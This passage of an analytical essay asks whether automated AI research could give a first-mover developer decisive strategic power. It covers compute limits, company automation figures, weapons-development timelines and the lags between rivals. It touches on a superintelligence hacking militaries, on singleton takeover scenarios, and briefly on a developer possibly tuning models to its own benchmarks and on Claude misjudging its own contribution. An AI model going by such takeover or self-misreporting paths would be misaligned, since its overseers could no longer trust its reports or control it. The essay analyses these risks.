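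The data can't show which version is right, because they cover only 27 company-years and the staff counts include people who do no research. The data on computing power are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version measures near-frontier experiments by this ratio, so it assumes that their number never changed. Whitfill and Wu say this could make the second estimate badly wrong. I would give it little weight as a measurement, although the idea behind it is plausible.

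Better software doesn't necessarily end the shortage of large experiments. If it cuts the compute needed for every experiment to a tenth, it does the same for the largest training run. A developer that uses the saving to train a larger model can then run no more experiments near the new model's size than it could previously run near the old model's size.

Machine researchers might manage with smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest training run can predict what will work at full size, researchers can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-sized run. Such extrapolation is already possible to some extent, as Chan and colleagues point out, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to extrapolate affects whether an explosion happens only if machines keep getting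 better at it.

Better research taste is a more general answer, and some advances in algorithms need no experiments. The size of the benefit from better taste is uncertain, partly because researchers develop taste mainly by running experiments and seeing which of their expectations were wrong.

### A laboratory with slower staff

If a shortage of chips makes extra researchers nearly useless, why do companies get so much from the ones they have? In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland turn this question into a thought experiment about three companies with the same total computing power.

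| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

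NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after machines have taken over its research. Each of its researchers works 50 times as fast as a person, including a factor of three for working around the clock, so its fifty years represent one calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with fewer, less talented staff who work 50 times slower.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that gaining labour should speed up progress about as much as losing it slows progress, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Chan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, saying that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or equally many working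 a tenth as fast.

Even in this argument for a large speed-up, most of the extra labour is wasted. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, each working 50 times as fast, so it has 2,500 times the labour but is expected to make progress only about 20 times as fast. At that rate, thirty years of software progress would take 18 months.

The argument is weakest where it infers the effect of gaining labour from the effect of losing it. When two inputs are complements, losing some of one can reduce output far more than a proportional gain would raise it. With a σ of 0.5 in the table above, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort by more than four-fifths, while a tenfold increase less than doubles it. Greenblatt and Lifland make the same point about wheat, which grows badly with a hundredth of the water but gains little from a hundred times as much.

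They doubt that AI companies are at such a balance point. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly today's mix of labour and computing power. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as many chips. If the aliens ran the same thought experiment about a company staffed at human speed, they would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers wouldn't help.

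This persuades me that more labour would bring some benefit, but it is a poor guide to how much. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* observes that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no methods designed for using them. Some of its troubles would come from that sudden mismatch, and a company that had always worked with so few people would have automated far more of its experiments. AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit, so the comparison exaggerates what it would gain.

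Another reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the ten-million-fold growth in computing power doesn't count, because the number of experiments near the size of the largest models may hardly have grown. The reader doubts that anyone could have invented reasoning models, or taught a model to use tools, by experimenting only on systems as weak as GPT-2. The reply is that AutomatedCorp could plan a training run about a thousandth of the size otherwise possible, which would let it run many experiments close to that scale. To make up for the smaller run, it would need a little over four years' worth of progress in algorithms at the normal pace, which would take about three months if it worked 20 times as fast.

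## Has faster machine work produced faster progress so far?

Greenblatt and Lifland had to reason from imaginary companies partly because real ones had published so little about their use of machine researchers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released figures showing an enormous rise in machine work within two years. Measures of what this work achieves have risen much less, although the newest estimate, from November 2026, suggests progress at Anthropic may now be speeding up.

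### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The percentage is the share of lines put into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the rest of the code includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

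The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and points to METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey that spring reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

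Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't advance AI research by four years, and Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from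 less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal documents and workplace messages, which its own models rated. If Claude misjudges how much it contributed, the index will include that error. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, plus any gain from Claude's help with other tasks.

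OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. In July it had reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This is some evidence that the AI is useful, since a company wouldn't use scarce chips this way unless it expected it to help. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

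All these figures about Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies themselves. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of its own automation, in a February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. METR learned little from the report's staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic has since promised more access, with plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see much of what its own employees see.

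### From more code to better results

Studies from outside the leading companies suggest that much of the extra activity does not lead to finished products. He et al. (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer, but a pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so this is still a measure of activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised software releases, which are closer to a result, by only 30%.

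Amdahl's law shows roughly how such a gap could arise. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the release process stays the same, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast when coding originally took a little over a third of the time. Even instantaneous coding would then raise the rate of releases by only about 56%. The 180% increase is the top of a range, so coding's real share could be larger.

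Releases are still a poor proxy for AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested research more directly. Agents did all the engineering on two research projects, and the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two projects are a very small sample, and the original researchers may have disliked approaches that differed from their own, but they were also the people best placed to notice that a result was trivial or wrong.

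Anthropic had a much better result in April 2026, when it gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

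The two experiments may have had different results because Anthropic's agents were trying to raise a numerical score, while Kirgis's had to satisfy experts. Anthropic also uses a numerical score to test how much Claude can speed up a small model's training code. Claude's average speedup on that test rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

The gains are much smaller when the starting code is already good. In the public contest to train NanoGPT quickly, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and people spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and that the models made only small contributions.

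Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose what to do next. It selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge their suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that always followed the models' advice would therefore often abandon a good plan for a worse one.

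### Is AI itself improving faster?

If machine researchers were already accelerating AI progress, newer models should be improving faster than the old trend. The most convenient public measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code then, about a year before Claude Code was released, so machine researchers probably didn't cause the faster trend.

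The slope has been roughly steady since then. Epoch AI put it at about 15 points a year using data to December 2025, and about 14 using data to September 2026. During that time, AI went from writing a small share of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Todd concluded in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Machines could have contributed to progress even if the slope is steady. Companies have had to add staff and chips every year to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find, and machine labour may now be supplying part of that extra effort. An acceleration would also take time to show up in the index. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, imply that the index gains about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles.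 If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. Doubling the pace of software progress would raise that to about 24. After three months the difference would be less than two points, which is easy to mistake for the effect of one unusually good or large model.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, may have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its capability may have jumped because Anthropic used more training compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models would improve more slowly. The essay also considers whether Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores look better than independent ones.

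In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic was assessing itself, and although it had no obvious commercial reason to understate the effect, a developer may prefer a low figure if a higher one would bring stricter safety requirements or more attention from regulators.

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that the pace of progress at the company has about doubled. Its figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR also warns that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

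The benchmark trend in that assessment comes from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, explains that this version covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so the steady public slope neither confirms nor refutes METR's estimate. The estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's September finding either, because a doubling over a few months might not last, and more training compute could produce one without help from machine researchers. But the estimate is newer than the September finding and comes from outside the company, so "no acceleration yet" is no longer a safe description of Anthropic.

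### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. The test in earlier forecasts, whether r is above 1, applies only once machines do all the research. Cunningham and his co-authors also cover the case where people still do much of it. Progress then accelerates without more chips or staff if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1.

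They set r at 1 because software efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third term at 6.5, which means that software must become about 15% more efficient to raise the Capabilities Index by one point. With r at 1, the next 15% will take just as long to find only if research effort has also grown by 15%. For progress not to slow, the middle term must therefore be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

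The paper tests this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the earlier model gave researchers no clear benefit, and for the later one it uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

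The fourfold figure is probably too high, and human labour is only one input to research, so the true return may well be below 9%. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and the table shows what each would imply, all else being equal.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
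|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

On the fastest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold shift of research computing towards AI coding suggests that research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold a year. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

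An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, or 9% if the true gain were only twofold. According to the paper, the return is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a METR (2026) note and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding that feedback isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore a best guess from poor data that mostly predate the models in METR's November assessment.

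### Lasting bottlenecks, or the last stage before automation?

One explanation for the gap between machine work and progress is that some obstacles remain and will persist. For example, Anthropic's engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Iyer thinks research taste will be especially hard to automate, because developers can't rerun the history of a field thousands of times to teach a model which questions were worth asking.

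Cunningham and his co-authors show how progress could speed up and then stall even if machines become superb at part of the work. If two processes each use half the computing power in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law means that the run will always need at least half as much computing power as before. Machines may improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at designing new kinds of model. A laboratory could then report ever higher automation figures while the models it sells improved no faster than before.

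The other explanation is that a gap like this is normal until automation is nearly complete. If machines do their share of the work instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed, automating the first half of research doubles its pace. So does going from 90% to 95%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, and a company could automate most of its research without speeding it up much. Chan and colleagues roughly agree. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

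Anthropic adds that AI research depends less on rare insight than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, all of which Claude does well. Anthropic also suspects that research taste is just another ability that models will lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The comparison with jokes is weak, because a developer can collect millions of jokes but has few examples of research programmes whose value is already known.

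Both explanations predict the gap, but they differ about what should happen as the human share shrinks further. If the bottlenecks last, Claude's share of research could rise from 26% to 60% or 80% with little change in the pace of progress. If they don't, each further rise should speed up progress more than the one before. METR's November estimate fits the second pattern better, but one estimate isn't enough to establish it. To test this properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and machine researchers, and what share of technical advances the machines produce. Cunningham and his co-authors ask the companies for these figures and believe the companies could publish them.

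## Could science and weapons development be compressed as much as software?

Better AI gives a developer power over its rivals only through what the AI designs, builds or does. The argument's third premise is that rapid progress in AI will carry over to technologies that matter in a conflict. Developing many of these technologies takes physical work with metal, chemicals or living cells as well as thinking.

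In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that weapons development could be compressed too. He imagines billions of machine scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, inventing new technologies day and night, and compares the result to fitting the military history of the twentieth century into less than ten years. Armies would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he thinks the leader could win without any godlike inventions.

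Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. By his account, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

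These figures are consistent if military technology advances about ten times as fast as it used to, because a lead of two or three years then equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years.

### What won the Gulf War

Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology alone can't explain the result. His evidence includes computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a small American force overran an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Researchers had reconstructed every vehicle's movements, so they could change one factor at a time and rerun the battle.

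The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand showed the Americans where the tanks were but stopped no shells. Their observation posts also failed to warn the main force. The Americans had thermal sights that showed them tanks through the dust. They also controlled the air, so Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles.

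| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly, but get no warning | 5 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | almost 50 |
| The Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| The Americans arrive strung out, as a poorly trained unit might | more than 25 |

Against a competent defence, the attackers would have lost most of their 68 armoured vehicles despite their better technology. Without that technology, they would have lost nearly as many even if the Iraqis had made the same mistakes. The coalition's low losses depended on the combination of its weapons, its skill and its enemy's errors, so technology has no fixed share of the victory.

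These are simulations of a single battle, and Biddle warns that simulation is not reality. But the real war gives his argument some support. Most of the US Marines' tanks were 1960s models without thermal sights or modern armour, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

Even what the weapons achieved is disputed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that manufacturers and the Defense Department had made many overstated or unverifiable claims about stealth aircraft and guided bombs. A Pentagon official quoted in The Spokesman-Review called the analysis simplistic, saying that the most complex weapons had faced the toughest defences. The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, puts Iraqi military deaths at probably no more than a few thousand, far below Aschenbrenner's range.

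Biddle's explanation may not weaken Aschenbrenner's conclusion. In the simulations, better technology made skill matter more, and a superintelligence might supply both. It could plan the attack and spot each mistake as it happened. But a rival could use a slightly older AI to avoid elementary mistakes, which would make it a much harder opponent than Iraq.

The comparison also leaves out how long the United States took to develop and build its weapons. A prototype of the F-117 stealth aircraft flew in 1977. The finished aircraft entered service in 1983, and the Air Force received the last of its 59 in 1990. The Army began developing the M1 tank in the early 1970s and got the first ones in 1980, but the version with the larger gun that fought at 73 Easting didn't arrive until the mid-1980s. For much of that time, engineers already knew how to make these weapons and were testing them, correcting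 faults and waiting for factories to make enough.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest version of the claim, which covers all technology. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

In the standard growth model they use, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. But even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. If research needed only thinking, that would produce more than 300 years of progress in that decade.

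MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs experiments and equipment, so they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. This still leaves a huge margin, but the margin is useful only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is as uncertain here as in AI research. If it can't, a tenfold allowance for physical delays would be far too small.

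They give several reasons to expect faster progress. Researchers with almost unlimited labour could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much time such changes would save.

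MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is a good answer to doubts about average progress, but it gives much less support to the idea that a leader could become a singleton. A leader needs progress in the particular technologies that would defeat its rivals, and centuries of progress in mathematics might not provide them.

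The Manhattan Project shows why weapons development is hard to speed up through research alone. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the past century happening ten times as fast, with the project starting in October 1926 and the first bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. The real project took about three years, and roughly nine-tenths of the money went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium. Most of that work would have remained even if the scientists had had a perfect design on the first day.

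### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would speed up biology only about tenfold, achieving in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100.

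He explains the gap with a list of things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster because the scientist is clever, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If a small error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.
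- People impose limits, through laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computation.

Amodei thinks these obstacles would slow progress less over time, because AI could develop ways around some of them, such as tests on cells that replace tests on live animals. He also thinks progress in biology depends heavily on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists new ways to measure or alter living things. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have saved much of that time.

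Amodei's forecasts distinguish how much research can happen at once from how soon the first results arrive. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" about 100 years in one, even though the average pace could be the same. Experiments must be done in a certain number of successive rounds, so parallel work can't eliminate the initial wait. A first mover with a short lead would be relying on its earliest results, which this wait delays most.

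People who believe in faster change think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people for the whole 5 to 10 years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that each increase in intelligence will achieve less than the one before. Neither side can show how many rounds of experiments a far smarter scientist would need.

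Some of the delays in ordinary science would matter less to a determined government, or to a machine that ignored the law. Blekhman lists ethics reviews, contracts between universities, and grants that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A weapons programme could skip most of these, but it would still have to wait for mice to breed and cells to grow.

Blekhman also describes a company called Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this mainly by reorganising the laboratory. It has its own animal facility, gets experiments approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. He takes this as evidence that AI wasn't the bottleneck, which seems right. But the example shows that people can remove some physical delays by planning well, and a superintelligence should be good at planning.

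All of these writers expect enormous change over a period of years. At a rate of a century of progress per decade, thirty years of progress would take three years, and ten hours would produce about four days' worth.

### A twelve-year programme

Suppose a new weapon needs five years of design, three years of testing and four years of production, one after another. If machines made the design work instantaneous, the programme would take seven years instead of twelve, making it only about 1.7 times faster.

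| Design | Testing | Production | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 4 years | 12 years | 1 |
| None | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years | 1.7 |
| None | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years | 2.4 |
| None | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 6 |
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 16 |
| None | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 10,500 |

Better thinking could shorten the later stages too. If the three years of testing consist of six rounds of six months, because engineers keep finding faults, a superintelligence whose designs needed only two rounds would finish testing in a year. It could also choose designs that existing factories could make quickly, even if those designs performed slightly worse.

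A leader might not need the full production run either. If the factory delivers at a steady rate, a tenth of the weapons are ready after about five months, and one or two might be enough if the weapon is sufficiently powerful. A government in a hurry can also accept risks that it would refuse in peacetime. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one, and it used its plutonium design less than four weeks after testing it once.

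These shortcuts could plausibly cut some weapons programmes to a year or two, but not to ten hours, unless the leader already has the hardware or doesn't need any.

### Simulation instead of experiment

Simulation could replace many of the remaining physical tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this in parts of materials science, robotics, biochemistry and the study of how drugs move through the body. A computer can run thousands of simulated tests at once, and can finish each one in far less time than the real event would take if the calculation is simple enough.

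But a simulation's accuracy depends on what its makers know about the thing it represents. American scientists check the country's ageing nuclear warheads by simulation and have not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. They can do this partly because they have data from more than a thousand earlier tests. AlphaFold likewise learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. There may be no such data for a new kind of weapon or material.

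Running more simulations can't correct an error that they all share. Searching through a billion designs may even make the error worse, because the highest-scoring design might owe its score to a mistake in the simulator. Engineers would then need physical tests to find the mistake. Simulation would probably let them run fewer, better-chosen tests than before, and it should speed up development most where scientists already understand the physics and have plenty of measurements.

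### Chips, factories and power stations

The same delays affect AI development when it requires more than better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could help make better AI.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and tools | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% |
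| Chip technology | The design of chips | Many months to print a stock of new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The percentages are rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. Forethought gives chip production the highest chance of continuing to accelerate, because doubling the robot workforce doubles the number of robots it can build. But chip production is also the slowest loop to start, so a developer could go round the software loop several times before its first new chip factory opened.

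The slower loops also involve more people. A single company could run the software loop on chips it already has, but better chips would require help from firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects mass production to favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. Each of these partners could learn what the leader was doing or refuse to help.

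Recent construction projects give an idea of the delays. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. However, it used an existing factory building and bought chips that other companies had already designed and made.

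A shortage of electricity may delay the largest data centres. Aschenbrenner says that new power projects in the United States can spend a decade in reviews and permits, whereas China built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. A government could remove many of the legal delays, but it would still need turbines, transformers and people to install them.

Robots could eventually speed up all this building. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an industrial explosion, in which automated factories make the parts for more automated factories and output doubles every few years or even months. If output doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. They expect a gradual start, because people would have to build the first capable robots.

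A country that invents a technology first still has to produce enough of it to use, so it could be years ahead in its designs but only slightly ahead in what it has built and deployed. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of competition between two economies, therefore models a lead in technology separately from leads in deployment and hardware.

### Where nothing has to be built

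The case for speed is strongest when the product is software. The clearest military example is cyber operations (breaking into, disrupting or defending computer systems). The design is code, much of the testing can be done on other computers, and production consists of copying a file. All three stages could run at close to machine speed, so the last row of the table for the twelve-year programme is not absurd in this case.

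Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improves very quickly, because the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking them before the AIs were widely deployed. The leader wouldn't need to build a fleet or a factory, because it would be attacking systems its rivals had already built.

Other digital work has the same advantage. Better software could improve drones, radars and missile defences already in service, as long as their hardware can run it. Faster analysis could get more from the satellite images and intercepted messages a government already collects. These improvements could make the leader's existing forces considerably more effective within days or weeks, though they wouldn't give it a new kind of weapon.

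Even so, an attacker's code has to work in somebody else's system, and the attacker may not know exactly what software the target uses or how it is set up. Code that works against a test copy may fail against the real system. Military networks may be cut off from the internet, and old equipment may have few computers to attack. Amodei includes existing software among the things that respond at their own speed, however fast the AI using them thinks.

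Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses. A rival with a slightly older system might fix most of the flaws the leader's AI would find. But writing a fix takes less time than installing it on thousands of machines that an army or a power company can't easily switch off, so a fast attacker might strike during the delay. The victim could also restore many of its systems within days or weeks. The leader would have to achieve something lasting before then, which might require physical forces it had not had time to build.

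## How far ahead would the first mover be, and could the second catch up?

Even a successful cyberattack gives a leader little lasting power if its rival soon catches up. The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the second mover will be too far behind to respond.

The first mover's lead can be measured by how much later the second mover reaches the same capability, or by how much better the first mover's technology is on a given day. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, illustrates the difference in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He describes two identical cars speeding up onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate.

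### How far apart rivals have been

Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategic technologies and, according to Katja Grace's summary of his book, found that the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The leads in the nuclear and space races span most of that range.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
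| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project sent home detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb, so secrecy doesn't explain why the atomic bomb is at the top. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. The United States, by contrast, could follow Sputnik within four months because its own satellite programme was already well advanced.

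AI developers have recently been closer together than most of these rivals. No company clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another repeatedly. A new model often ranks first for only a few months, and the ranking also depends on the test.

Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed models by four months. This limits how far a serious rival can fall behind, at least while developers keep publishing such models.

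Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the same figure gives a rough idea of the gap between Chinese and American developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well on several mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a lead of four to eight months for rivalry between a leading country and a follower. It takes that range from the AI Futures Project, where it was a judgement made for a scenario rather than a measurement.

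All these comparisons depend on what companies release. A laboratory uses new systems internally first, so it could be further ahead than its products suggest. A model that scores well on public tests may also be weaker at work the tests don't cover.

### Six months on an accelerating curve

The worked example from Chan and colleagues can show how a constant lag affects the gap in capability. In that example, software efficiency doubles in the first 4.5 months after machines take over all the research, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose two developers with equal numbers of chips follow this curve, one six months behind the other. Until they automate their research, each doubles its efficiency every 4.5 months. When the leader automates, its software is therefore about 2.5 times as efficient as the follower's (2^(6/4.5)).

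| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software efficiency | Follower's software efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 13 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 15 | 59 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 17 | 512 | 10 | about 50 |
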